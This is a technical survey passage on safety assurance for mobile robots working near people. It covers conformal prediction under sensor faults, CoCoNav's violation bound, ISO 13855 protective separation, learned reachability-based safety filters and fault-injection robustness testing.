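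Suppose a blocked UWB signal shifts a worker's measured position by a constant $b$. The history is shifted by $b$, so the forecast is too. Write the forecast as $\hat{y} = y + b + \varepsilon$, where $y$ is the worker's true later position and $\varepsilon$ is the remaining error. The robot later measures $y + b$ and records a score of

$$\lVert (y + b) - \hat{y} \rVert = \lVert \varepsilon \rVert ,$$

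although the forecast was really wrong by $\lVert b + \varepsilon \rVert$. With a shift of 1 m and a remaining error of 0.1 m, the robot records 0.1 m when the true error is at least 0.9 m. If most tracks in the log had this fault, the regions could appear to have 95% coverage and contain almost nobody.

A sudden change in the shift has the opposite effect and makes the regions too large. If the worker turns round during the forecast and the radio path clears, the measured position jumps by a metre, and the robot records a large error for a forecast that may have been accurate. Regions that are too large are inconvenient, but safer than regions that are too small.

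Persistent ghosts also corrupt the scores. Suppose a log has 99 scores from real people, and a reflection of someone standing at a packing bench adds another 99 that are close to zero. The formula now picks the 190th smallest of 198 scores. Since 99 of the lower scores come from the ghost, this is only the 91st smallest score from a real person. The miss rate for real people rises from 5% to about 9%, but the coverage in the robot's log still looks correct.

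For a fixed calibration set, developers can avoid both faults by measuring people's positions with overhead cameras. They must still feed the predictor the robot's flawed tracks, so that the scores reflect sensor errors. The adaptive methods are harder to protect, because in normal use the robot has no independent record of where people went. A persistent shift would cause the robot to shrink its regions. One sensible compromise is to set a minimum radius from camera data and allow the online update only to increase it.

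### CoCoNav and its accounting of failures

Like ADE, conformal scores leave out people the robot never tracked. They also leave out people whose tracks end before the forecast can be checked. Some of these people will have turned sharply or walked behind something, so the remaining scores may come from easier cases.

*CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) includes such failures in its guarantee instead of assuming they don't occur. The system forecasts people's paths with a neural network. For each step ahead, it keeps an error radius that grows after misses and shrinks after successes. An additional term tracks the accumulated excess of misses and makes the radius infinite if the excess becomes too large.

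The planner treats the regions as soft limits, so it can always produce a path, though the path may cut through one. A separate check then tests whether the path keeps the required clearance plus the error radius at every step. If the path fails, the system checks a few prepared alternatives, such as holding still, slowing down or braking in a turn. If none passes, the robot brakes anyway, and the system records that it had no certified action.

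This leads to a bound on how often the robot is closer to someone than the required clearance:

$$\text{violation rate} \;\le\; \delta + r_T + \text{missing-track rate} + \text{no-certified-action rate} .$$

Here $\delta$ is the target miss rate and $r_T$ is a term that shrinks towards zero as the number of steps $T$ grows. The logic is that any violation must have a cause on the list. Either the person was outside the region, or the robot had no track for them, or it was carrying out an action that had failed the check. Suppose the target miss rate is 5%, a relevant person has no track in 3% of steps, and no action passes the check in 2% of steps. Once $r_T$ is negligible, the robot violates the clearance in at most

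$$5\% + 3\% + 2\% = 10\%$$

of steps. The true rate could be much lower, since many misses are harmless and the causes can overlap.

The bound holds even if people change their behavior or react to the robot. This is a considerable strength given the problems described above, but part of it comes from counting some failures under a different term. When the radius becomes infinite, the person is certain to be inside it, so the step can't count as a miss. No action can pass the check either, so the step counts as one without a certified action.

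The vanishing term also vanishes slowly, roughly as

$$r_T \approx \frac{\pi\,C_{\text{sat}}}{2\ln T} ,$$

where $C_{\text{sat}}$ is a tuning constant. If it were 0.1, $r_T$ would be about 2.6% after 1,000 steps, including a small extra term, and 1.1% after a million. At ten steps a second, that is the difference between 100 s and 28 hours.

To use the bound, an operator must measure the missing-track rate with external cameras. The proof also assumes the measured positions are correct, and Guo and colleagues list sensing and state-estimation noise as a limitation of their calibration. A UWB shift that distorted both the forecast and the score would not appear in any of the four terms.

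The system also allows for more error than necessary in crowds. Its error score is the square root of the sum of everyone's squared errors, and it allows each person that much error. If each of 12 people has an error of 0.3 m, the score is 1.04 m. Using the largest individual error, as Lindemann and colleagues suggest, would give 0.3 m and still cover everyone.

Guo and colleagues tested CoCoNav in a simulated 10 × 10 m area with 4, 8 or 12 pedestrians walking towards the robot, across its route or in mixed directions. In every setting, the robot reached its goal in time in at least 80% of runs and had a collision in at most 10%. With 12 people crossing its route, two other planners reached the goal in only 10% of runs. An adaptive conformal planner that treated the regions as strict limits had few collisions but was often too slow. With eight people walking towards the robot, this planner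 took 102 s, compared with 39 s for CoCoNav, and never finished within the time limit.

Each setting had only ten runs, and ten runs without a collision are consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26%. The collision rate for the same mixed-direction scenario with eight people was 10% in the main comparison and 20% in a later one, a difference of one run. The success rates are a poor measure of safety because a run could count as successful despite a collision.

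In another test, Guo and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table gives averages and standard deviations for tests with eight pedestrians.

| Planner | Smallest distance to a person (m) | Time to goal (s) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Regions as nearly strict limits | 0.65 ± 0.28 | 46.8 ± 13.9 |
| Regions as soft limits, no check | 0.52 ± 0.08 | 26.8 ± 1.6 |
| Soft limits with the check | 0.56 ± 0.04 | 28.8 ± 1.5 |

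The soft limits account for most of the gain in speed. The check adds about 2 s of travel time and increases clearance by 4 cm, a modest improvement from a small sample. The planner uses radii of 0.35 m for the robot and 0.25 m for a person, so the two would touch when their centres are 0.60 m apart. If the reported distances are between centres, an average of 0.56 m is less than that.

Guo and colleagues compared three calibration methods by the gap between the radius and the actual error. At one step ahead, the gap was about 2 cm for all three. At 12 steps, it was 0.46 m for CoCoNav and 0.54 m for a simpler version without the accumulated-excess term. The older adaptive method had a gap of 0.39 m, but that figure excludes the frames in which its radius had become infinite.

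The system also ran on a four-legged robot with a LiDAR and a camera, with detection at 10 Hz and planning at 50 Hz on small onboard computers, which shows that the method is fast enough for real hardware. The paper reports no collision, coverage or missing-track rates for the robot, so the terms of the bound remain unmeasured outside simulation.

### Average coverage, single encounters and collisions

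The 95% coverage of a prediction region is an average over everyone the robot meets, so coverage can be lower for some people. Suppose a robot meets 1,000 people, 50 of whom are stepping out from behind shelves. If its regions miss 20 of these 50 and 30 of the other 950, coverage is 95% overall but 60% for the people stepping out.

Li and colleagues found a similar pattern over time. In the crossing test, the ellipses covered 88% of one-step-ahead positions after 2.5 s, 74% after 10 s and 90% after 20 s. The circles covered 88%, 52% and 91% at the same times. Average coverage over a long run could look acceptable despite such a dip if the run included plenty of easy driving.

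A developer can calibrate the hard cases separately, with one radius for people emerging near corners and another for people in the open. Each group then needs its own calibration scores, and the robot has to identify a person's group before making the forecast. This is worth doing for blind corners, which are already on the map, but it is much less practical for people about to turn around suddenly, because the robot can't easily identify them in advance.

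Coverage is also different from the probability of a collision. A worker who leaves the region by walking away from the robot still counts as a miss. In Binny and Dixit's three-agent simulation, 40.4% of positions were outside the regions calibrated once, but only 2.3% of runs had a collision. The first rate is per forecast and the second is per run, so there is no fixed conversion between them. The agents also kept replanning and avoiding one another after a bad forecast.

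A 95% coverage guarantee is weak for a robot that meets many people. The earlier target of about one collision in a working year allowed a risk of one in 50,000 at each corner. A developer relying on coverage alone to support that figure would need at least 49,999 independent calibration encounters to obtain a finite radius, and with that minimum the radius would be the largest error among them. Conformal regions are more useful for deciding how much room to leave in ordinary driving, alongside a stopping mechanism that handles the cases they miss and doesn't depend on the forecast.

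## Worst-case motion bounds and independent protective stops

A stopping mechanism that doesn't depend on the forecast has to account for every movement a person could make. Engineers describe these possibilities with a reachable set, which contains every position a person or robot could occupy by a given time under stated limits on motion.

### How far a person could get

If the only limit is a top speed $\bar v$, a person last measured at $p_0$ must be somewhere in

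$$R(t) = \{\, p : \lVert p - p_0 \rVert \le \bar v\,t + e \,\} ,$$

where $e$ allows for measurement error. This is a disc whose radius grows steadily, so its area grows with the square of the time. At 1.6 m/s, and with $e$ left out, the radius is 0.64 m after 0.4 s and 2.88 m after 1.8 s. At the end of the usual 4.8 s forecast it is 7.68 m, and the disc covers 185 m². The bound is therefore useful for the second or two that a robot needs to stop, but not for planning a route through a busy hall.

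A conformal region contains 95% of people, provided they resemble the people in the calibration data, while the disc contains everyone who stays below the speed limit, whether or not anyone like them was recorded. The disc remains valid during a shift change or when people change direction because of the robot. But someone running at 3 m/s covers 5.4 m in 1.8 s and can leave the disc, so an operator who relies on it still needs to estimate from data how often people run in that building.

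The claim also depends on bounding the robot's own motion. As described earlier, a planner with a formal worst-case guarantee still collided in simulation, partly because its model of the car's motion was inaccurate.

### Protective separation

A robot can stop before a person reaches it if it starts braking while the person is still far enough away. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), the standard known as ISO 13855, calls this minimum the separation distance. The 2024 edition added a calculation for machines that move. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a maker of safety equipment, gives the formula for an unknown direction of approach as

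$$S = K\,T + S_M + D_{DS} + Z .$$

$K$ is the person's approach speed, which is 1.6 m/s for walking, and $T$ is the time from detection to standstill. $S_M$ is the distance the machine travels in that time. $D_{DS}$ is the distance part of the body can reach past the safeguard before triggering it, and $Z$ covers other effects such as measurement uncertainty, reflection and weakening brakes.

For a machine at constant speed $v_0$ that then brakes at a rate $d$ for a time $t_m$, the travel is

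$$S_M = v_0\,T - \frac{d}{2}\,t_m^2 = 1.5 \times 1.8 - \frac{1.5^2}{2} \approx 1.58\ \text{m} ,$$

which is the warehouse robot's stopping distance. In the same 1.8 s, a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 2.88 m. The two add up to about 4.46 m before the allowances $D_{DS}$ and $Z$. The table repeats the calculation for lower speeds.

| Robot speed (m/s) | Time to stop (s) | Person's travel (m) | Robot's travel (m) | Separation before allowances (m) |
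|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.5 | 1.80 | 2.88 | 1.58 | 4.46 |
| 1.0 | 1.30 | 2.08 | 0.80 | 2.88 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 1.28 | 0.28 | 1.56 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.11 | 0.99 |

Most of the separation distance comes from the person's movement, but a shorter stopping time reduces both that movement and the robot's own travel. Weaker braking increases both. If a dusty floor cut the deceleration from 1 m/s² to 0.7 m/s², the separation at 1.5 m/s would rise from 4.46 m to 5.97 m. Pilz's guide sensibly recommends using the highest of ten measurements when the response time is measured, but those ten have to include the worst floor and the heaviest load.

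A robot can also slow down as people come closer, so that it always keeps the separation required at its current speed. ISO 13855 calls this speed and separation control.

The standard explicitly excludes running, jumping and falling, and it applies to the protection of people aged 14 and over. These limits are reasonable for a warehouse that the public can't enter. On a pavement, or in a hospital corridor with visiting families, a running child is foreseeable, and a distance based on 1.6 m/s would be too short.

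### Safety scanners and driverless trucks

Any standard written for a particular type of machine also takes precedence over ISO 13855. For a warehouse robot, that standard is *Industrial trucks* (ISO 3691-4, 2023), which covers driverless trucks, and ISO explicitly includes autonomous mobile robots among them. The 4.46 m is therefore a useful check on a design, but it isn't necessarily the distance that ISO 3691-4 requires.

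The truck standard ISO 3691-4 has one clause on detecting people in the truck's path and another on testing that detection. According to *Safety Scanner calibration*, a page from the test-target maker Acktar, trucks must detect people with bumpers or "virtual buffers", which are typically zones monitored by a laser scanner. The page adds that any contactless protective equipment must comply with the IEC 61496 series. ISO 3691-4 also sets minimum performance levels, which grade how reliably the safety-related parts of a control system do their job, for safety functions, as a white paper published by Process Online explains. Some of the standard's requirements apply to the company that uses the trucks.

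A safety-rated scanner uses the same basic measurement as an ordinary LiDAR, but its task is much simpler. It signals a stop if anything enters a preset zone, and it doesn't have to identify the object as a person or track it. Acktar gives the reflectance of the required dark test piece as 1.6% to 2.0% at the scanner's wavelength, so a scanner that passes the test should also detect someone in black trousers.

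IEC 61496-3 (IEC, 2025) sets requirements for the design and testing of these scanners but leaves the dimensions of the detection zone to others, so a certified scanner can still have a zone that is too small. If an integrator sets a 2 m zone on the warehouse robot, the scanner will work as specified, but the robot will stop too late for somebody walking towards it.

### The case for relying on the stop

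If the robot always kept the full separation from everyone in view and braked whenever someone came closer, it would stop before a walking person could reach it, whatever the predictor had forecast. A bad forecast could delay the robot but couldn't make it hit that person while moving. On this view, developers should focus on the scanner, the brakes and the protective zone, and treat the predictor as a comfort feature.

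The argument for an independent protective stop is good because the scanner that triggers it needs no position history, so padding, identity switches and changing labels can't affect it. In the Tempe crash, the car's software detected the pedestrian but forecast the wrong path. A function that responded to any object within a preset distance wouldn't have needed a forecast. A protective stop is also far more practical to test. A team can measure a robot's stopping time repeatedly in an afternoon, while confirming a low enough collision risk at blind corners would take a huge number of trials.

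The argument only works if the stop is independent. Most robots change the size of the protective zone with their speed, and IEC (2026) covers automatic zone selection in IEC 62046, its standard on applying protective equipment. The stop remains independent of the predictor if the measured wheel speed selects the zone. But if the planner selects a smaller zone because the forecast shows everyone walking away, the predictor becomes part of the safety function and needs the same assurance as the rest of it. CoCoNav brakes when no action passes its check, but this fallback isn't independent either, because the check uses the same tracks as the planner.

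### Where the stop falls short

Shelving also blocks a scanner's view, so the robot would still have to slow down before a blind corner. Ordinary stopping tests may not reveal this problem. ARRNet's *Safety Stopping and Collision Avoidance Test Procedure v1.2* (2025), written for agricultural robots, uses obstacles that are stationary or appear 5 s before the robot arrives. At 1.5 m/s, the warehouse robot would be 7.5 m away when the obstacle appeared, with plenty of room to brake.

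In a warehouse aisle 2.2 m wide, the zone has to be long and narrow, because the shelves would trigger the stop if it extended 4.46 m to each side. A worker who steps into it from a side aisle is at most 1.1 m from its centre line and could reach that line in 0.7 s. A forecast can help here, because a person approaching from the side may be a danger well before they are "in the path".

A ghost reflection that enters the zone looks like any other object, so a pane of glass beside a regular route could stop the robot repeatedly. Each stop from 1.5 m/s adds about 1.5 s for braking and accelerating, plus any wait before restarting. With a 2 s wait, a hundred false stops a day add up to about six minutes. That delay is tolerable, but the stops may tempt staff to shrink the zone or to use muting, which temporarily suspends the protective function. A filter that removes ghosts before the data reach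 the stop function could also remove a person. Trimming the zone wherever the map shows glass would make the robot's localisation part of the safety function.

Many safety scanners sweep a single horizontal plane. A plane 20 cm above the floor detects the shins of a standing worker but would miss someone leaning out from a shelf at the height of the robot's load. Scanners and cameras that monitor a volume can help, but they have gaps too. DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains that the monitored volume shouldn't reach the floor, because the sensor would treat the floor as an obstacle. It warns of a risk whenever the gap beneath the volume is more than 200 mm.

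Some robots have no safe way to stop quickly. A self-balancing robot has to keep adjusting its wheels to stay upright, and cutting the power could make it fall on someone. A delivery robot that stops halfway across a road could be hit by a vehicle. To stay safe, these robots need to make a controlled manoeuvre, which requires some knowledge of where people and vehicles are going.

Crowding is probably the most common difficulty. According to the table, a robot passing someone about 1 m away may drive at only 0.25 m/s. If people stand at random with one person per 10 m², the nearest is on average about 1.6 m away, which allows 0.5 m/s. With one person per square metre, the average distance is 0.5 m and the robot could hardly move, since a person can walk 0.48 m during the robot's reaction time alone. An operator who wants useful speeds has to let the robot get closer to people than the worst-case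 bound permits.

That choice determines how much assurance the predictor needs. If the robot always keeps the full separation, it doesn't need an assured predictor to avoid people it can see. But if it passes a worker at 1 m/s with 1 m of clearance because the predictor forecasts that the worker will keep walking straight, the worker's safety depends on that forecast.

### Forecasts that widen when a person departs from them

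One compromise is to trust the forecast while the person behaves as expected, and to widen it when they don't. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, assume that people tend to choose movements that bring them closer to a goal. The probability of a movement $u$ from position $x$ is

$$P(u \mid x;\beta) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(x,u)}}{\sum_{\tilde u} e^{\beta Q(x,\tilde u)}} ,$$

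where $Q$ is higher for movements that lead more directly to the goal. If $\beta$ is large, the model expects people to take nearly the best route. If $\beta$ is zero, every movement is equally likely. Other researchers usually interpret $\beta$ as how rational the person is. Fisac and colleagues use it as the robot's confidence in its own model, because a person who swerves round a coffee spill is behaving sensibly even if the robot can't see the spill.

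Suppose a worker's goal is 5 m ahead and each step is 0.5 m forwards, backwards, left or right. If $Q$ is minus the total distance walked, the probability of a step to the left is 0.5% for $\beta = 10$ and 23% for $\beta = 1$. A robot that considers only these two values and initially assigns 95% probability to $\beta = 10$ lowers it to 30% after one step to the left and to less than 1% after two. Its forecast then spreads out to both sides. At 1 m/s the two steps take only 1 s, but the warehouse robot travels 1.5 m in that time.

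Fisac and colleagues track about ten values of $\beta$ and gradually discount older observations, so confidence in the prediction model can recover. Their planner accepts a plan if the estimated probability of collision is at most 1%, and adds a worst-case bound on how far the robot may stray from its path. They demonstrated the method with a quadcopter flying around one walking person at up to 0.25 m/s in each direction. The model assumes that the person doesn't react to the robot, which is cautious if people normally step aside but wrong if they step towards it.

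The widened forecast is still weaker than a worst-case set. In the four-direction example with $\beta = 0$, a worker who walks steadily to the left for four steps follows a path with probability $(1/4)^4$, or about 0.4%, which is below the 1% threshold even though this is an ordinary way to walk. The model treats unexplained motion as a random walk, which covers much less ground than a straight one.

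Combining the confidence estimate with reachable sets avoids this. *A Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability-Based Framework for Predicting and Analyzing Human Motion* (2019) jointly calculates the positions a person could reach and the robot's belief about that person by then. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) makes the reachable sets depend on the person's assumed range of movements and the robot's confidence, so the robot can update the sets while driving. For example, when confidence is high, the robot might limit the set to directions within 30° of the forecast. The worker's reachable set after 1.8 s would then be a wedge of 4.3 m² instead of a disc of 26 m², and the robot would switch to the disc if the worker turned beyond that range.

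The switch to a wider set can come too late. If the robot is passing 1 m from the worker at 1.5 m/s when the worker turns towards its path, the worker reaches the path in about 0.6 s, but the robot needs 1.8 s to stop. Widening the set protects people only if the robot already has enough room for the wider set when it switches.

Sensor errors complicate this further because the robot can compare its forecast only with the measured track, not the true path. Jitter looks like erratic walking, which lowers the robot's confidence and makes it more careful. A steadily growing UWB error can look like a person walking in a straight line, so the robot may stay confident while its forecast drifts away from the worker's true path.

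### Learned safety filters

Like the occlusion filter described earlier, a learned safety filter changes the controller's commands only when necessary. To decide when, it needs a function that measures how safe each situation is. This function must account for speed as well as distance, because a robot 1.5 m from a wall is safe when stationary but can't avoid hitting it when approaching at 1.5 m/s.

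Reachability analysis provides a better measure. For each situation, it finds the evasive manoeuvre that keeps the most clearance and records the smallest clearance during that manoeuvre. A negative value means no manoeuvre avoids the collision. Computing this value on a grid of all possible situations is slow, and the work grows exponentially with the number of variables. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (Derajić, doctoral dissertation, October 2026) trains neural networks to approximate the result quickly enough to use on a moving robot.

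The networks in most of the dissertation's methods learn only a correction to the measured clearance $c(x)$:

$$\hat V(x) = c(x) - \hat r(x) , \qquad \hat r(x) \ge 0 .$$

For a robot driving straight at a wall, the right correction is roughly its stopping distance. At 1.5 m/s the correction is 1.58 m, so a robot 2.0 m from the wall would have $2.0 - 1.58 = 0.42$ m of clearance left after full braking. Since the correction can't be negative, the filter never classifies a situation as safe if the robot is already touching a detected obstacle, however badly the network performs. But the network can still underestimate the correction. If it learned 1.2 m instead of 1.58 m, the computed clearance at 1.3 m from the wall would be 0.1 m, when a crash was already unavoidable.

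VertexCBF, the method Derajić finally tested among crossing pedestrians, gets its training examples from a search. For many types of robot, the most effective evasive action at any instant is at a corner of the permitted range of inputs, such as full braking with a full left turn. If the two inputs are acceleration and turning rate, the range has only four corners, so the search tries sequences of those four actions and keeps the most promising. The network learns from the results, and for most of the systems tested, training also penalizes it for violating the equation that the exact solution satisfies.

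For the robot and one pedestrian, the network's input is the pedestrian's relative position and heading and the two speeds. In simulated checks, 0.16% of the situations that it classified as safe led to a violation. With several pedestrians, the filter combines the separate values into one, $h$, which is close to the lowest. It then looks for the command nearest to the original that satisfies

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -2.8\,h .$$

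If $h$ is 0.5 m, it may fall no faster than 1.4 m/s, and if it is 0.1 m, no faster than 0.28 m/s. The permitted approach speed therefore decreases as the robot nears the limit. If no command satisfies the condition, for instance because a pedestrian has just appeared at close range, the filter still returns a command, which violates the condition.

### The October 2026 pedestrian trials

Derajić ran VertexCBF on a delivery robot that detected people with its own LiDAR and cameras. The planner had no safety constraints, so the filter handled all collision avoidance. In each of ten trials, one or two pedestrians deliberately crossed the robot's path, and there were no collisions. In the run shown in detail, the safety value briefly fell slightly below zero as the pedestrians passed.

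Derajić had trained the network with robot and pedestrian radii 5 cm larger than the real ones, to allow for wheel slip, delays and noisy tracking, so a slightly negative value didn't mean contact. If both radii grew by 5 cm, the total margin was 10 cm. A person walking at 1.4 m/s covers that distance in 0.07 s, and the averaging step in the camera pipeline described at the start lags by about 9 cm. The margin is reasonable for small errors, but it would not cover a 2 m error in a worker's measured position caused by hidden feet.

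The trials did not compare the filter with any other method, and Derajić calls them a deployment demonstration. They show that the filter can run on a real robot with real perception, but ten trials without a collision are also consistent with a true collision rate of up to 26%, as noted for CoCoNav. The filter does not depend on a learned forecast, but its model makes a simple forecast by assuming that people keep their heading. It therefore does not plan for worst-case pedestrian motion.

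A separate set of trials in the same dissertation did compare RNTC-MPC with other planners. RNTC-MPC builds a learned safety measure into the planner and assumes that people keep a constant velocity. The robot's top speed was 0.5 m/s, and each planner used a 1 s horizon. Each planner was tested in ten trials, five with one pedestrian and five with two.

| Rule for avoiding people | Successful trials | Mean travel time (s) |
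|---|---:|---:|
| Keep a distance from forecast positions | 4 of 10 | 13.0 |
| Also limit how fast the distance shrinks | 7 of 10 | 14.0 |
| Avoid velocities that lead to a collision | 7 of 10 | 14.7 |
| Learned safety measure (RNTC-MPC) | 10 of 10 | 12.8 |

RNTC-MPC, which uses the learned measure, did best without driving more slowly. Its lead over the planners in the two middle rows is less certain. If RNTC-MPC and one of those planners were equally good, the other planner would have all three failures by chance about one time in ten. The comparison also didn't include a planner that stopped whenever someone came close.

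Derajić's crowd simulations used a third method, a filter that allows for pedestrians turning at up to a set rate. With 5, 10 and 15 pedestrians who made no effort to avoid the robot, the filter succeeded in about 95%, 92% and 82% of runs. The best competing planner succeeded in 64% in the densest crowd. Some simulated pedestrians turned more sharply than the filter allowed for, and others may have come within its 3.3 m detection range too late. The filter also checks each pedestrian separately, so it could find that the robot can avoid one person by turning left and another by turning right, when it can't do both. Derajić doesn't determine how many failures each of these caused.

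All these filters use the robot's ordinary detections and tracks, so false detections and missed people affect them too. The filters may well reduce how often a protective stop has to act, but a robot that uses one still needs a stop with its own sensor and its own connection to the brakes.

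## Robustness tests before deployment

Trials with working sensors and one or two walkers, such as the ten crossings above, show little about how a robot behaves when glass, shelving or a worker's body corrupts its measurements. Developers can cause these failures on purpose before deployment to test robustness, which is how well the system performs over a stated range of errors and conditions.

A claim of robustness means little without that range. *SNAP* (2026) tested a robot in simulated crowds, with 500 runs per setting. When pedestrians walked at 0.5 to 0.8 m/s, the robot succeeded in 82.0% of runs with 10 pedestrians and 73.2% with 16, which suggests that it copes fairly well with crowding at those speeds. With 13 pedestrians, its success rate fell from 84.4% when they walked at 0.5 m/s to 45.2% at 1.3 m/s. The worker in the warehouse example moves slightly faster than that.

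"Robust to noise" is vague because it could refer to 5 cm of random scatter or to an ultra-wideband (UWB) distance reading that is 6 m too long for three seconds. A usable claim would be that the robot keeps at least 0.3 m from a worker crossing at up to 1.6 m/s, provided that the UWB reading is at most 6 m too long for at most 3 s and no other sensor fails. A developer can test that claim, and an operator can check whether the errors on site stay within those limits.

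### A ladder of tests

Developers can start with cheap, controlled tests and move up to slower, more realistic ones.

| Test | What it can reveal | What it can't reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded data with injected faults | How much a known fault changes the forecast | Whether real faults look like that, or how people react to the robot |
| Real tracker output | Errors that nobody thought to inject | Which fault caused which error |
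| Closed-loop simulation | How an error leads to a stop or a collision | Anything the simulator leaves out |
| Staged robot trials | Real braking, delays and reflections | Rare events, or how people behave when surprised |
| Supervised operation | Situations that nobody planned | What would have happened without the supervisor |

Controlled tests are still needed alongside realistic ones, because injecting one fault at a time can show what caused a failure. If a robot stops for no visible reason in a real aisle, it may be impossible to tell whether the glass, the tracker or the planner was responsible.

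Recorded data can be used to test decisions as well as forecasts. *Decision-Level Error Attribution and Depth-Aware Safety Evaluation of Monocular RGB Human Tracking* (2026) places a stationary virtual robot at many points in three ETH and UCY scenes and checks when the software would have ordered a stop. A dangerous approach counts as missed if the software orders no stop while it lasts. This measure is more closely related to safety than average displacement error (ADE), but the paper states that it doesn't demonstrate collision avoidance. The tracker received the correct identities, so the test excludes identity switches. In the ETH scene, a pose detector found only 9% of people in a six-frame check of the overhead view, so the test there used the true positions.

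### Injecting faults in the warehouse example

The best place to inject sensor faults is before the tracker, because a false detection can then start its own track or take over a real person's, as it could on the robot.

To simulate reflections from the glass partition, the test software can mirror each of the worker's LiDAR points in the plane of the glass, using the formula given earlier. It should add a reflected point only when the line from the robot to that point passes through the pane. In the earlier example, that line crosses the glass 2.14 m ahead of the robot, so a pane that ended 2 m ahead would produce no ghost. The tests should include moments when the shelving hides the worker but not the reflection.

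To simulate occlusion, the software can draw lines from the robot to points on the worker's outline and delete every point whose line is blocked. A worker coming out from behind a shelf then appears to walk more slowly than they really are, as would happen with a real worker. The software has to recalculate at every step which points are blocked, because a robot that keeps farther from the shelving sees the worker sooner.

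Simulated ultra-wideband (UWB) errors should depend on which way the worker is facing. The software can estimate the facing direction from the walking direction, then draw from errors measured at the robot's radio settings with a clear or blocked signal path. The errors should stay similar while the worker faces the same way and affect all the robot's anchors together.

Developers should vary the size and duration of each fault, and combine faults. Useful durations would range from a single scan to several seconds, including the robot's 1.8 s stopping time. With four sizes and four durations, each fault has 17 settings, counting its absence. Three faults then have $17^3 = 4{,}913$ combinations, or about 246,000 runs at 50 runs each. A selection of 289 combinations can include every pair of settings for any two faults and needs 14,450 runs. It would leave out most three-way combinations, so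 developers should add any they have reason to worry about, such as glass that reflects both laser and radio while the worker's body blocks the direct radio path.

Each run with a fault should be paired with a fault-free run that has the same starting conditions. For both, developers should record how many people the robot missed, its smallest clearance, its stops (and whether anyone was in the way), and its delay in reaching the goal. Clearance or collisions alone can be misleading. *Fly Whiskers Meet LiDAR* (2026) warns that stalled robots can avoid contact. In one of its test conditions, which was unlike the training data, one robot averaged 4.9 collisions per run but never completed its task, while another averaged 11.4 and succeeded in 58.4% of runs.

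### Comparing the effects of different faults

*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki et al., 2025) compared six faults in 18,356 simulated runs. A self-driving car had to cross a street between five other cars, and the faults altered the positions its controller received. The table gives the odds of a collision relative to runs without an injected fault.

| Injected fault | Relative odds of a collision |
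|---|---:|
| A car is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is missing | 4.92 |
| All positions are rotated | 2.52 |
| A false car appears | 2.23 |
| All data arrive late | 1.81 |
| Distances are too long or too short | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Missing a car was more dangerous than detecting one that wasn't there, and the same is probably true for a robot and a worker. But the averages hide large differences. Rotating the positions 25° to the right multiplied the odds by 7.23, while rotating them to the left had no significant effect. A delay of 0.29 s had no significant effect, but a delay of 0.58 s tripled the odds. A developer who tested only leftward rotations and short delays could have wrongly concluded that the car was robust to both faults.

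The results for distance are less convincing. When faults were set to last for a whole run, the smallest distance to another car was 1.73 m shorter on average. But these faults were active in only about 18% of the runs in that group, so they would have had to shorten the distance in affected runs by an average of about 9.5 m, which is more than the 8.62 m average without faults. Something else must have differed between the two sets of runs. The collision results look sounder, since the odds didn't rise when faults were rare, but the same problem calls for some caution.

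The intermittent faults were also very short, averaging 29 ms even at the highest setting of 50%, because the software decided every 14.5 ms whether to apply one. A worker behind a pillar can disappear for a second or more, which is much longer than these faults but much shorter than a whole run.

### Why independent noise is a weak substitute

Many robot papers test simpler errors. *Don't Risk It!* (2026) adds independent Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 5 cm to the LiDAR distances, in 50 runs per setting. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) adds small Gaussian errors and sets some readings to the maximum distance. The simulator in *Learning Social Robot Navigation By Sensing Human Legs* (2026) also corrupts a random 6% of the laser beams, setting half of them to zero and half to the maximum.

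Testing with independent errors on each beam is better than assuming perfect sensors, but these errors largely cancel. If 14 beams hit a worker, 5 cm of independent noise on each shifts their average distance by only about 1.3 cm. If each beam has a 6% chance of failing independently, the chance that all 14 fail in the same scan is about one in $10^{17}$. A shelf between the robot and the worker blocks all 14 beams at once and keeps blocking them until the worker comes out.

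Dropping scans at random also rarely produces long gaps. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) drops each scan with a probability of 30% and repeats the last one instead. At ten scans a second, a one-second gap requires ten drops in a row, which has a probability of about one in 170,000. The paper is still a good model for stating the tested range. It specifies 5 cm of noise, a 200 ms delay, and false readings at 10 cm in 12% of the beams within a 40° forward cone. The false readings occur in 0%, 20% or 40% of scans.

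Researchers working on road vehicles have developed more realistic error models. *CoPEM* (2022) describes models with a separate detection rate and position error for each part of the view. *EMPERROR* (2024) notes that a detector's errors often depend on an object's relative position, on nearby objects and on the map, and searches for plausible errors that would make the planner behave dangerously. An error model for warehouse robots could use different error rates beside glass, at the ends of shelves and in the open. The time-correlated noise used to train predictors could also help test them.

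There seems to be no published count of how many navigation papers test sensor faults. Recent examples suggest that simple LiDAR noise is fairly common in crowd simulations, while reflections of people and radio errors that depend on body orientation are rare.

### Simulated UWB errors fitted to real ones

A developer can make injected errors more realistic by fitting them to measurements. Tang, Liu and colleagues did this in *GAIA* (2026) for a vehicle that uses UWB anchors on traffic cones to locate the boundary of a road work zone. They adjusted a simulator to match the errors in an outdoor dataset, then checked the result. The table presumably gives burst lengths in consecutive measurements.

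| Source of errors | 95th percentile (m) | 99th percentile (m) | Outliers (%) | Mean burst length | 95th percentile of burst length |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Real measurements | 0.51 | 1.13 | 1.2 | 5.7 | 29 |
| Simulator before fitting | 1.06 | 1.85 | 5.6 | 2.6 | 9 |
| Simulator after fitting | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.7 | 3.2 | 12 |

Fitting brought most of the figures closer to reality but made the largest errors too mild. Before fitting, the simulator produced too many outliers, which was the safer mistake. Afterwards, it produced about half the real number. Its long bursts were less than half as long as the real ones, and long bursts are especially dangerous for a predictor because they can look like a person's movement.

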